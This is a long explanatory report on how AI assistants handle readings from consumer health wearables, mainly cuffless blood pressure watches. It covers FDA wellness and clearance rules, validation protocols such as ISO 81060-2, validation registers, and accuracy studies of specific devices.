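# How AI assistants should respond to readings from unvalidated consumer health devices

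## Consumer health readings and the assistants that interpret them

Consumer health devices are the watches, rings, arm cuffs and phone apps that people use at home to measure blood pressure, blood oxygen, heart rhythm, sleep or fitness. People now ask AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, what their readings mean. Many of these devices have not been shown to be accurate, so a sound answer depends on how far the reading can be trusted. Little research examines how assistants judge this, and most of the relevant evidence comes from related work, such as accuracy studies of the devices and tests of chatbots on other medical questions.

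Suppose a user writes that their smartwatch has just shown a blood pressure of 168/104, says they feel fine, and asks whether to worry. The first number is the systolic pressure, the peak in the arteries as the heart beats, and the second is the diastolic pressure, the low point between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A true average at that level would count as high blood pressure under every major guideline. But a single watch reading doesn't establish the user's average, and the user hasn't mentioned most of what a nurse would want to know.

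An assistant can learn little from the word "smartwatch" about how the device measures blood pressure. Some watches inflate a small cuff in the strap. Others estimate pressure from light shone into the wrist, and some of these need regular calibration against an arm cuff while others have no calibration. The message also omits the conditions under which the reading was taken. Climbing stairs, drinking coffee or talking can raise blood pressure for a while, and a wrist that hangs below the heart gives a higher reading than one held level with it. The user may also have taken a dozen readings that day and sent only the alarming one.

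The user's history is also missing, and it can change the answer. If the user already takes blood pressure tablets and got 165/100 from an arm cuff last week, the watch reading adds little new information. If the user is 24 and every earlier reading was near 115/70, a faulty measurement is a serious possibility. If the user is pregnant, a true systolic pressure of 168 needs urgent assessment, so doubts about the watch matter much less.

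### From sensor to assistant

A watch without a cuff measures blood pressure indirectly, by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. That amount rises and falls as blood pulses through the vessels underneath. A loose strap, cold hands or movement will spoil the signal. Even a clean signal doesn't show whether the wearer had rested first or had just finished an argument.

The maker's algorithm then filters the signal, discards the noisiest stretches and estimates blood pressure from the shape and timing of the pulse, sometimes also using the wearer's age or a calibration reading. The device reports only a single pair of numbers, leaving out the waveform, the failed attempts and anything the software computed about signal quality. Makers seldom publish these algorithms in full. A software update can also change an algorithm, so the same watch may give different results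 after the update.

A blood pressure reading of 168/104 looks as precise on a watch as it would on a hospital monitor. The watch shows no margin of error, and any limits on the reading's use appear in small print elsewhere. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, checked the small print for Google's Blood Pressure Trends, a feature that produces a monthly report and may warn of high blood pressure. The text restricts the feature to general wellness and information, a label for low-risk products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review before sale.

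How a user shares a reading affects how much context the assistant gets with it. A typed message includes only what the user thought to mention, which is often just the number. A screenshot usually also shows the time and the look of the app, and perhaps a chart of the past week, but rarely the device's exact model or software version.

Linked data gives an assistant the most information. Apps write measurements to a store on the phone, such as Apple Health or Google's Health Connect, and the assistant can read them with the user's permission. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the assistant receives only what an app shares through the store, and a figure such as a sleep score may be missing or calculated differently from the one in the maker's app. The user also picks which categories to share, so a blood pressure reading can arrive without the context that would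 explain it. Linked data can also be out of date. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that a medication may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it.

Errors can also enter after the number has left the device. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe two common ways to give an assistant wearable data. A connector puts the whole record into the model's input, or a set of tools lets the model request specific data. Either way, the model has to do arithmetic on a messy record. Two devices may have counted the same steps, a flight may have split a night's sleep across two dates, or the last sync may be days old. The researchers built an intermediary program that does the computing with tested code and sends the assistant a short summary, including the sources, how recent the data are, and warnings about their quality. They compared it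 with the whole-record approach on 100 questions and nine models, using invented people whose true values they knew.

Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher with the intermediary. The gain fell to about 7 points when the analysis excluded runs in which the whole-record models hit their output limit, as well as one question whose reference answer matched the intermediary's own rule. This is evidence about handling records. The experiment did not test whether an assistant can tell that a sensor is wrong, and better record handling would not reveal that. The intermediary also checks incoming data for physically impossible values, but this check would not catch a false reading of 168/104, because many people do have that blood pressure.

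### Terms for judging a reading

Testers judge a device by comparing it with a **reference method**, the accepted way of measuring the same thing. For blood pressure, this is typically trained observers using an arm cuff; for blood oxygen, it is a laboratory analysis of blood from an artery.

A **validated device** is a model whose readings have agreed with the reference method within set limits, in a published or listed test, for stated users and conditions. Validation covers only those users and conditions, so an arm cuff that passed its test in seated adults may not have been tested in pregnancy. It also covers only the measurement tested, so good evidence for a watch's heart rate readings does not validate its blood pressure readings.

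An **unvalidated device** is one with no known test of this kind for the measure in question. A new ring might track blood oxygen accurately and still be unvalidated until somebody tested it and made the result public. Companies use "validated" more loosely. When Samsung (2026) announced an assistant for its health app, it promised recommendations "validated by a team of physicians and certified health coaches". That claim is about the advice, not the sensor.

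**Bias** is the part of a device's error that stays the same from reading to reading. If the user's true systolic pressure is 150 and the watch always adds 12, the average will be 162 however many readings the user takes. **Random error** is the part that varies. A watch with no bias might show the same user 141, 158, 152 and 149, which average 150.

Real readings contain both kinds of error. The 168 in the opening case could be a true 150, plus 12 of bias and 6 of random error. Following advice to repeat the reading a few times on the same watch would remove most of the random error but none of the bias. Detecting the bias requires a **confirmatory measurement**, which is a repeat reading with a validated device or by a clinician.

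Bias matters less when readings are used to track change, because a constant error cancels out if the same watch supplies both the old and new figures. The intermediary that Kodathala and colleagues built uses this by comparing a value with the median of the last 28 valid days from the same source and restarting the baseline when the user switches device. An assistant can therefore have decent grounds for telling a user that a number has risen even when it has little basis for saying the number is high.

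Some devices issue a warning instead of a number, so their accuracy has to be measured differently. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags. If it warns 80 of 100 people who have high blood pressure, its sensitivity is 80%, and it misses the other 20. **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the device does not flag. If it gives no warning to 90 of 100 people with normal blood pressure, its specificity is 90%, and the other 10 get a false alarm.

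How likely a warning is to be correct also depends on the **base rate**, which is how common the condition is among people like the user, whatever their readings. If 10 in 100 people in one group have high blood pressure and 60 in 100 in another, the same warning from the same device is much more likely to be false in the first group. An assistant that doesn't know the user's age and medical history can only roughly guess the base rate.

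### Deference, calibrated doubt and escalation

**Deference** means treating the reading as correct and building advice on it. A deferential reply to the opening case would tell the user they have high blood pressure and move on to diet and drugs. Deference is harder to spot when the reading is normal. An alarming reading tends to prompt a second measurement, but if the watch shows 118/76 and the assistant replies that all is well, a user whose systolic pressure is actually 150 no longer has a reason to check.

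**Calibrated doubt** means giving a reading the weight that evidence about the device supports. If a watch shows a blood pressure of 168/104, the assistant would explain that the reading is high enough to check soon but too uncertain to draw conclusions from. It would ask which watch the user has and what they were doing beforehand, and suggest repeating the measurement with a validated arm cuff after sitting quietly for a few minutes.

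An assistant that dismisses every consumer reading fails this definition, as does one that believes every reading. Boxall recounts offering his wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics at several medical appointments within a month. All of them told him that such devices "aren't very reliable" and set the data aside. This is one man's experience, and it did him no harm, since the staff ran proper tests and found nothing wrong. But a clinician who ignores a watch can measure the patient's blood pressure with a cuff. An assistant can't take its own measurements, so if it discards the reading, the user is left with nothing. It therefore has more reason than a clinician to use whatever information a doubtful reading contains.

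**Escalation** means telling the user to seek care from a person and stating how urgently. The urgency must be stated because "see a doctor" could mean tonight or next month. An assistant can escalate while doubting the reading. If the user with 168/104 had also reported crushing chest pain, the right reply would have been to send them to emergency care, even if the watch was unreliable. **Over-referral** is the mistake of sending a user to more urgent care than the case needs. Across millions of users, it would fill clinics with healthy people. Boxall already expects this strain from wellness alerts that end by advising users to see a doctor.

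### Who is asking, and which assistants take the data

OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In March, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) reported over 50 million consumer health questions a day across Microsoft's products. A West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 US adults found that one in four use chatbots for health information (covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, April 2026). It also estimated that about 14 million people had skipped seeing a provider because of information or advice from AI.

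None of these figures separates questions about device readings from other questions. The closest evidence is a UK poll of 2,000 adults that Boxall cites. More than half wore a device that tracked health or fitness, and 60% had looked at such data without understanding it. More than 60% searched online for answers, and 28% consulted a medical professional.

Until recently most device readings reached an assistant because somebody typed them in. During 2026 the large companies built direct connections:

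- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI announced a separate health space in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and opened a redesigned version to US adults on the web and iPhone in July. In late November it reached Android phones through Health Connect, as Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, lists Garmin, Oura and WHOOP among the compatible wearables and notes OpenAI's own caution that consumer trackers can misread sleep or heart data.
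- **Claude.** Anthropic began connecting its assistant to Apple Health and Health Connect in January, as a beta for paying US subscribers; Fortune (2026) covered the launch.
- **Copilot Health.** Microsoft's service draws on more than 50 wearable devices as well as US hospital records. It opened in March with a waiting list.
- **Google Health.** The Fitbit app took this name in May, as Helgren (2026), in *A new era for your wellness*, announced. Subscribers get a Health Coach that runs on Google's Gemini model, with a footnote that it is "not intended for medical purposes".
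- **Samsung's Health Assistant.** A beta for eligible US users started in July. It covers sleep, activity, nutrition, mindfulness and vital signs.
- **Apple.** A rebuilt Health app appeared in September in the first test version of iOS 27.2, according to Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 introduces Apple Health app overhaul, here's what's new*. MobileSyrup's *Apple redesigns Health app with Siri AI at its core* (2026) describes an app with the company's AI at its centre.

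Google and Samsung each make both the watch and the assistant, so they could give the assistant the signal quality and known error that a shared health store leaves out. Neither company's announcement mentions doing so.

The connections also allow a reading to affect a reply without the user mentioning it. OpenAI found in early testing that more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, and it now lets ChatGPT use connected data in any chat, with the user's permission. A doubtful blood pressure reading could therefore affect a reply about weekend exercise. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also send an unprompted update when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. In the opening case, the user knew that the number came from a watch and could answer questions about it. When the assistant brings up a reading first, the user may not know which device produced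 it or remember what they were doing at the time.

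## What clearance, wellness labels and validation lists show

Once the user with the 168/104 reading names the watch, an assistant can look up its official status. People often confuse four facts about a device. A company may sell the watch as a wellness product. The FDA may have cleared its blood pressure feature, which allows the company to sell it as substantially equivalent to a medical device already on the market. Researchers may have validated the feature by following a published test procedure, called a protocol. A register such as validatebp.org may list the model among monitors that passed such a test. Any one of these can be true without the others, and each supports the figure of 168 to a different degree.

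Some sellers add to the confusion by calling their products "FDA registered". This means only that the company has listed itself and its product with the FDA, and the agency may never have evaluated the product.

### How the FDA's position changed

In 2025 the fitness band maker WHOOP launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gives a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure, without seeking clearance. The company argued that the feature served wellness and was not a medical device. The FDA rejected that argument in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, on the grounds that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the maker writes in a disclaimer. The agency had evidence that people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also cited the display, a gauge with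 green, yellow and orange zones, and WHOOP's marketing phrase "medical-grade".

According to the letter, a falsely low estimate from the band may lead someone with high blood pressure to stop worrying. When a doctor's cuff later gives a high reading, doctor and patient may attribute it to white coat hypertension, a rise caused by the clinic visit itself, and treatment may start late or never. An assistant that accepted the band's low figures would make this mistake more likely.

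The FDA did not accuse WHOOP of inaccuracy. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then validated the results against clinical readings. Those figures give the size of the training data, but a user deciding whether to believe a reading needs to know how large the errors are.

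On 16 September 2025 the FDA extended its warning to every brand. *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) advises consumers against using any unauthorized watch or ring feature that claims to measure or estimate blood pressure. The FDA said the wellness policy does not cover these features because they are neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

Less than four months later, the FDA changed its policy. Under its *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, issued on 6 January, a product that estimates blood pressure with a non-invasive sensor may count as a general wellness product only if its maker intends it solely for wellness and not as a substitute for a cleared device. The product also must not guide specific clinical action, and it must not show values that mimic clinical ones "unless validated". The FDA gives the example of a wrist-worn device for judging activity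 and recovery that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure. It classes this device as low risk, "provided the product has validated values for blood pressure".

The FDA had taken the opposite view in its July letter: "Providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function." The guidance presents no new accuracy data to explain the change. At a later town hall for manufacturers, FDA staff called the new text a clarification and said it was consistent with easing regulation of low-risk technology as the agency gains experience with it.

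WHOOP modified its feature, and the FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. MedTech Dive reported that month that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that users would not take it as a clinical classification. The FDA's closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), says the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature as modified. The letter does not cover other WHOOP products or later modifications, and it does not address accuracy.

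This history can mislead an assistant that relies on old text. In February 2026, the FDA's September warning was still online, and it still said that these features fall outside the wellness policy. An assistant that repeated it might tell a user that their watch is being sold illegally. An assistant that knew only the outcome of the WHOOP case might say that the FDA now accepts the readings. The agency has decided not to enforce certain rules, but that doesn't settle whether the readings are accurate.

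### Who checks the "validated values"

The guidance gives testing by the manufacturer and peer-reviewed clinical literature as examples of validation. It sets no error limit, sample size or reference method. At the town hall, Aneesh Deoras, an assistant director at the FDA, confirmed that there are "no specific requirements for validation". The agency encourages makers to consider existing standards and publish their results, but in practice a maker can run the test itself, choose the pass mark and keep the result private. The FDA can ask for a summary of unpublished results but doesn't have to.

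A watch can therefore meet the FDA's condition and still be unvalidated, because nobody has published or listed a test of its blood pressure readings. The guidance also states that falling under the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A clean safety record is weak evidence, since the FDA does not enforce its rules on reporting device problems for these products. But the wellness label isn't evidence of inaccuracy either, because a company with a good sensor may prefer that route to avoid the cost and delay of a review.

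The wellness policy also limits what a device can tell its user. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional when a result falls outside the usual range, but it may not name a disease, call the result abnormal or give a clinical threshold. In Deoras's example, a wellness product may notify a user whose resting heart rate reaches 100 beats per minute, the threshold doctors accept for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heart rate). The notice can say only that the user's heart rate has been high and that they should check with a doctor if this is unexpected.

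These notices are worded mildly because of the wellness policy, so an assistant should not assume that the result itself is mild. A user who receives one has good reason to ask an assistant what it means. If the assistant answers that 168/104 is "stage 2 hypertension", it supplies the clinical interpretation that the maker left out to stay within the policy. That gives the user something that sounds like a diagnosis without making the reading any more reliable.

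Besides optical watches, the wellness label may cover a device with an inflatable cuff, depending on how the company intends people to use it. An assistant therefore can't assume that every cuff has clearance. The guidance also includes a portable monitor that tracks blood oxygen during exercise and hiking, but it excludes anything that pierces the skin, such as a glucose sensor with microneedles. Who the device is for also matters, and Deoras noted that measuring blood oxygen in infants may not be a wellness use.

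### What clearance adds

Clearance means reviewers outside the company have looked at the company's evidence. The FDA advises consumers to search for their device by name in its database of 510(k) clearances. Authorized blood pressure devices generally have the product code DXN.

Such a search can miss a device that is listed. Dozens of companies make these devices and sell them under multiple brand names, so the name on the box may not match the one in the database. The search can also return a match for the wrong feature. For example, a watch may be cleared to detect an irregular heart rhythm but not to estimate blood pressure.

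Even a matching clearance doesn't show that a device has been validated. The American Heart Association points out that clearance does not require a device to pass a formal clinical validation protocol. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and it can support that claim in more than one way. Many cleared devices have still been through clinical studies. In its 2025 letter to WHOOP, the FDA mentioned that the labelling of cleared blood pressure devices describes the variability found in such studies. Clearance is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but an assistant can't determine from clearance alone which test the device passed or how large its errors were.

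FDA officials make a similar distinction in drug and device trials, where companies increasingly use wearables to measure outcomes. They advised trial sponsors not to treat a device's clearance as validation of the outcome it measures, and to validate that outcome in the intended patients, according to *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

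### What the FDA's draft asks of cuffless devices

The FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft published on 23 January, recommends how companies should test a cuffless device before applying to sell it as a medical device. Companies may propose another approach. The FDA still marked it as a draft in March, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

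The draft describes three tests because many of these devices are calibrated with a known cuff reading. If the cuff gave 130/80 this morning, a watch that only repeated 130/80 would look accurate for the rest of the day.

- **Static test.** This checks accuracy just after setup, with the user seated and resting. The watch that only repeats its calibration reading could pass.
- **Stability test.** This checks whether accuracy lasts for the whole period stated on the label. If the label promises 28 days between calibrations, the company tests on day 1, at around day 14 and on day 28.
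- **Change test.** This checks whether the device follows a real rise or fall in blood pressure. A large change means at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the starting point. At least 30% of the measurements should be large increases and at least 30% large decreases. The watch that repeats its calibration reading would fail.

The change test also applies to devices that use personal details such as age and weight, because a device could produce a plausible number from those details alone. The FDA asks companies to assess each test separately. If they pooled the results, many easy readings at rest could hide a failure to detect change.

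The basic sample is 85 adults aged 21 to 50, at least 30% of them women and at least 30% men. A company that wants to include other groups should generally test at least 85 more people from each. The draft's examples of such groups include people over 50, children, pregnant women, people with arrhythmias and people on drugs that act on the blood vessels. A test on the basic sample would therefore apply to the user with the 168/104 reading if they were 24, but would give little support for a reading taken during pregnancy.

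The draft takes its pass limits from ISO 81060-2, the international standard for clinical tests of automated blood pressure monitors. For devices that take readings at intervals, the reference method is a trained person listening with a stethoscope as a cuff deflates. The device's mean error must be no more than 5 mmHg in either direction. The standard deviation of its errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, must be below 8 mmHg. A second limit allows less scatter as the mean error grows.

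These limits allow sizeable errors. If a device's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation just under 8 mmHg, about one reading in five will be off by more than 10 mmHg, and about one in twenty by more than 16. A device that passed could easily show 168 when the true pressure is 157.

A mean error of zero also doesn't guarantee that the device is unbiased for a particular user, because the test averages errors over many people. If a device read 6 mmHg too high for half of them and 6 mmHg too low for the other half, its mean error would be zero. With modest random error, it could pass even though its readings were biased for everyone tested.

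Averages can hide differences between groups in the same way. Under the draft, at least 25% of participants should fall in each of three bands on the Monk scale, a ten-point scale of skin tone. In a sample of 85, that is at least 22 people per band. If a watch read 9 mmHg too high in the 22 people with the darkest skin and had no bias in the other 63, its mean error over all 85 would be only 2.3 mmHg. If the errors within each group had a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the overall standard deviation would be about 7.2 mmHg, so the watch would still meet the basic limits. According to the draft, a company may need a larger sample to show that characteristics such as skin tone don't affect accuracy.

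Another standard, IEEE 1708, specifically covers wearable cuffless devices, but the FDA recognises only part of it. The agency thinks the measurement method in the standard's 2014 edition does not give valid measurements and the pass limits lack statistical justification. The draft directs companies to ISO 81060-2 for both. If a company says only that its watch "meets IEEE 1708", an assistant still needs to know which method and limits the company used.

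All of this applies to companies that want to sell a medical device. A company that markets its product for wellness can show the same kind of reading, such as 168/104, after a test it designed itself. It may follow the draft voluntarily, but users can't tell unless it publishes the results.

### Published tests and registers

A published validation study is more useful than a status label because an assistant can read the details. The study should identify the device model, describe the protocol and participants, and report the size of the errors. Who paid for the study also matters, since a company can publish its good results and leave out the others.

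Registers save users from finding and judging the studies themselves. The American Medical Association set up the US list, validatebp.org, where independent reviewers check evidence that manufacturers submit. STRIDE BP does similar work internationally with the support of hypertension societies. Chatbots have recommended unvalidated monitors to people shopping for one, so a register is a good source for an assistant that suggests a confirmatory measurement.

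A device may be missing from a validation list because it failed a test, because its maker never applied, or because it is too new. An assistant should say that it found no listing and avoid calling the device inaccurate on that basis. A listing applies to the device model, so it doesn't show that the user's own unit is accurate. That unit may be damaged or have a cuff that is the wrong size for the user's arm.

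### The position in the European Union

How EU law treats a product also depends on what the maker intends it to do. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a blood pressure monitor with a medical purpose generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The maker must also provide a clinical evaluation, but the regulation does not prescribe ISO 81060-2 or any other blood pressure protocol. The regulation does not cover lifestyle and well-being software, so it has no equivalent to the FDA's condition that values be validated.

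European users may point to the CE mark on their watch, which shows that the maker declares that the product meets the applicable EU rules. For a watch, these include rules on radio equipment, so an assistant has to find out whether the mark covers the blood pressure feature as a medical device. The answer can also depend on the user's country, because the same watch may have a medical feature in Europe and only a wellness version of it in the United States.

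### When a validation no longer applies

A validation covers only one model, measure and population, and it can lapse. If an update changes how a watch turns its signal into a blood pressure estimate, the old test was done on software that the user no longer runs. The FDA limited its closeout letter to WHOOP's feature "as modified" and asked the company to contact it about future modifications. If a device needs calibration, its validation can also lapse without an update. A watch tested for 28 days after calibration has no evidence of accuracy on day 40. An assistant that finds a good study for the user's watch should therefore check the software version, the date of the last calibration and whether the participants resembled the user.

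| Status | What it supports | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness product | The maker sells it for healthy living. In the US, clinical-looking values should have some validation behind them. | The test method, the size of the errors and whether anyone outside the company has seen the results |
| FDA clearance | The FDA reviewed the maker's evidence and found the device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. | Whether it passed a formal clinical protocol, and whether the clearance covers the feature in question |
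| CE mark as a medical device | The maker declares that it meets EU medical device rules, generally after an outside assessment. | Which accuracy test the maker used and how large the errors were |
| Validated under a published protocol | The model's errors stayed within stated limits in the people and conditions of the test. | Accuracy in other groups, after software changes and for one particular user |
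| Listed on a register | Reviewers accepted evidence that the model passed a recognised protocol. | The condition of the user's own unit and how well they use it; a missing entry does not show inaccuracy |

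## How accurate consumer devices are, measure by measure

A device's official status seldom shows how large its errors are. An assistant needs validation studies to judge that, and they usually report two figures. The mean difference from the reference method estimates the device's bias across the group studied. The **limits of agreement** give the range that contains about 95% of the individual differences. A watch with a mean difference of 1 mmHg and limits of −19 to 21 mmHg is nearly right on average, but a single reading could easily be off by 15 mmHg. The user with the 168/104 reading has only that one reading, so the limits matter more to them than the mean difference.

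For measures such as sleep and calories, researchers often report the mean absolute percentage error instead. This is the average size of the error, in either direction, as a percentage of the true value.

### How much testing there is

The broadest count comes from *Keeping Pace with Wearables* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024), a review of other reviews that the team plans to update with a new search every six months. By June 2024 they had found 24 systematic reviews, covering 249 separate validation studies and 430,465 participants. They also listed 310 wearables released by 20 makers since 2003. Only 34 of these (11%) had a validation study for even one measure. Assuming every device reports five common measures, checking them all would take 1,550 tests, and researchers had done 54 (3.5%).

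These figures count devices that somebody tested, whatever the result, so the share with proven accuracy is probably smaller. The count also misses any study the 24 reviews left out. Doherty and colleagues rated only two of the reviews as high quality and half as low. The 11 measures the reviews covered did not include blood pressure or glucose, where errors can do the most harm.

*Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a second and larger umbrella review, reached a similar conclusion. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2026) examined 42 reviews covering more than 150 device series to find out whether people with long COVID and similar illnesses could rely on wearables to pace themselves. Only heart rate and the detection of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, had comparatively strong support. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its literature search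 dates from February 2023, so most of the devices in it are several generations old.

*Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) is a newer narrative review from the University of Michigan and Hope College, with a literature search that ran to June 2026. Lepley, Davis and colleagues did not pool results or grade the quality of studies, so their error figures are typical values from the literature. To interpret those figures, they usefully suggest considering how many assumptions separate each measure from the signal the sensor records. Pulse rate is close to that signal because each heartbeat produces a pulse of blood that the optical sensor can detect. Blood pressure is much further from it, so the same sensor can give a good heart rate and a useless blood pressure.

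### Blood pressure: how calibration can flatter a device

Cuffless devices infer blood pressure from the pulse in one of two main ways. Some measure how long the pulse wave takes to travel along the arteries. When pressure rises, the artery walls stiffen and the wave moves faster, so a shorter travel time suggests a higher pressure. In practice, a wearable often measures the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the pulse's arrival at the wrist. Other devices use only the shape of the optical pulse wave. Neither method gives a pressure in mmHg without a further step, because the same change in timing can mean a rise of 10 mmHg in one person and 20 mmHg in another.

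Calibration usually supplies that step. The user takes a reading with an arm cuff and enters it, and the software sets its estimates to match. Cohen and Brady (2025) point out in *Top Things to Know*, a summary of the American Heart Association's position, that these estimates often represent change from the calibration reading, so an error in that reading carries into every later estimate. If the user had just climbed the stairs and the cuff showed 15 mmHg more than usual, the watch may read about 15 mmHg too high until the next calibration.

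Calibration also makes it easy to overrate a device. Proença, Ambühl and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Method-comparison study between a watch-like sensor and a cuff-based device*, in which 67 people wore an optical sensor and a conventional arm monitor for 24 hours. The researchers tested both the sensor's estimates and a dummy method that repeated each person's calibration value all day and night.

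| Systolic error, mean ± standard deviation (mmHg) | Optical sensor | Repeating the calibration value |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour average | −1.8 ± 6.2 | −2.3 ± 6.9 |
| Daytime average | −1.5 ± 6.6 | −6.5 ± 7.2 |
| Night-time average | 0.4 ± 7.5 | 11.5 ± 8.4 |

The dummy measured nothing after calibration, but over 24 hours it did almost as well as the sensor, and its errors fell within the basic ISO 81060-2 limits of 5 and 8 mmHg. It read 6.5 mmHg too low during the day and, because blood pressure normally falls during sleep, 11.5 mmHg too high at night, and these errors offset each other in the 24-hour average. The real sensor agreed with the arm monitor on the direction of the night-time change in 98.5% of recordings.

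This is a good result for the sensor, with some reservations. Its developer, a Swiss research centre, ran the study with a university hospital. The researchers calibrated the sensor afterwards, using the six daytime moments with the cleanest signal, which no user could do at home. Because blood pressure falls at night in most people, a device programmed to show a fall every night would also have scored well on direction. Measuring the size of the fall is a harder test, and the sensor's errors there had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, against a typical fall of 15%.

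A high correlation can mislead in the same way. *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction* warns that such a correlation may only reflect how widely pressures differ between participants.

 The same paper gives the remedy: compare the sensor with the latest cuff value carried forward, and credit it only for what it adds.

Calibration also drifts over time. In *Blood Pressure Measurement Based on the Camera and Inertial Measurement Unit*, researchers calibrated a smartphone method once and followed 15 people for a month. The average systolic difference stayed acceptable, but the scatter tended to grow and the diastolic values were unstable. Arteries change with age and disease, and over shorter periods with exercise, sleep, posture and medication. The estimates may therefore be least dependable when a user has just started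 blood pressure tablets and wants to know whether they work. Lepley and colleagues note that a cuffless wrist system cleared in 2025 for home use needs recalibrating every 24 hours.

### Blood pressure: what the studies found

*Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* cites a review of 23 validation studies in which the mean difference from the reference in systolic blood pressure ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 mmHg. Single readings can be very inaccurate even when the mean difference is small, as happened with one cheap watch.

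López-Ortiz, García-Chico and colleagues (2025), in *A Smartwatch or Just a Watch?*, tested the KC08, a low-cost watch with an optical sensor. They seated 100 adults in a quiet room and took ten pairs of readings from each, one reading with the watch and one with a validated arm cuff. The watch's mean systolic error was 3.5 mmHg, within the 5 mmHg limit, but the limits of agreement ran from −28 to 35 mmHg, and the watch's readings had almost no correlation with the cuff's (0.04).

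The watch gave nearly everyone a similar, normal result. Its systolic readings averaged 112 with a standard deviation of 6, while the cuff's averaged 109 with a standard deviation of 15. Guessing 112 for everyone would have produced slightly narrower limits of agreement with the cuff than the watch did. Repeated readings on the same person varied by less than 2%, so a user who measured three times would have seen nearly the same number each time and trusted it more. A watch like this would hardly ever show a reading as high as 168, so the greater danger is that it shows a normal reading, such as 114, to someone whose pressure is 168.

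The study included only five participants with an average systolic pressure of 140 or more, and all participants were white. The researchers also used one user account for everybody, which could have affected the readings if the algorithm uses personal details. The result applies to the KC08 and shouldn't be generalized to every cuffless watch.

More expensive devices and longer averages don't necessarily solve the problem. *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management* compared average daytime pressures from a cuffless wrist monitor and a home cuff, which 25 patients used over the same weeks. The comparison covered 72 periods, with 5,790 cuffless readings and 1,300 from the cuff. That much averaging should have removed most of the random error, but the cuffless systolic averages were still 4.9 mmHg higher on average. The differences had a standard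 deviation of 11.3 mmHg, and the correlation was a moderate 0.57. If those differences follow a bell curve, a cuffless average of 168 would be compatible with a home cuff average from about 141 to 185. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the two devices didn't measure at the same moments.

Watches with an inflatable cuff in the strap measure blood pressure much as an arm cuff does. *Wrist-based wearable oscillometric blood pressure monitoring during Ramadan* (Attar, 2026) compared one of them, the Huawei Watch D, with an upper-arm monitor in 101 healthy people who were fasting. The mean systolic difference was about 1 mmHg, but the limits of agreement were 18 to 21 mmHg on either side, so a single watch reading of 168 could correspond to an arm reading in the high 140s. *Evaluation of Blood Pressure and Heart Rate Measurements*, a preliminary report on the later Watch D2, found larger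 errors when people stood than when they sat.

A confirmatory measurement can also be wrong. In *Comparison of two validated oscillometric devices in a home-like setup*, 121 adults used a validated wrist monitor and a validated upper-arm monitor. The systolic readings differed by 9.8 mmHg on average, with limits of agreement from −25 to 44 mmHg, and the gap widened at higher pressures. The upper-arm monitor was more precise. An assistant that suggests checking a watch reading should therefore specify an upper-arm cuff and explain how to sit and where to place the cuff.

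### Why the heart associations advise against cuffless devices

Two professional bodies have reviewed this evidence. The American Heart Association's scientific statement *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure* (Cohen, Byfield et al., December 2025) concluded that nobody had yet adequately checked the accuracy and efficacy of the devices on the market, and that current ones may be inappropriate for clinical use. The European Society of Cardiology's statement *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Ochoa, Abreu et al., May 2026) does not recommend using the devices for clinical decisions because their accuracy has not been sufficiently validated.

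The American reasons mostly concern the difference between test conditions and daily use. Cohen and Brady explain that most validation takes place just after calibration, with people sitting still. Users wear the devices while they walk, sleep and work, and movement, posture and sensor position all affect the readings. Accuracy may also vary with skin tone, age, body build and health. Cohen and Brady also say that a protocol has existed since December 2022 for cuffless devices that measure continuously, but that there is no ISO protocol for those that take readings at intervals.

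Even if the sensors were perfect, cuffless blood pressure readings would be hard to interpret. Doctors know what an average of 150 on an arm cuff means for the risk of stroke because researchers have followed people with such readings for decades. Nobody has done this for people with thousands of wrist readings taken at the gym or in bed. The European statement lists normal values for cuffless readings among the work still to do. *Continuous assessment and research on enhanced blood pressure control*, a pilot study in which pharmacists guided cuffless monitoring, used the thresholds for 24-hour cuff monitors because there were none for cuffless devices.

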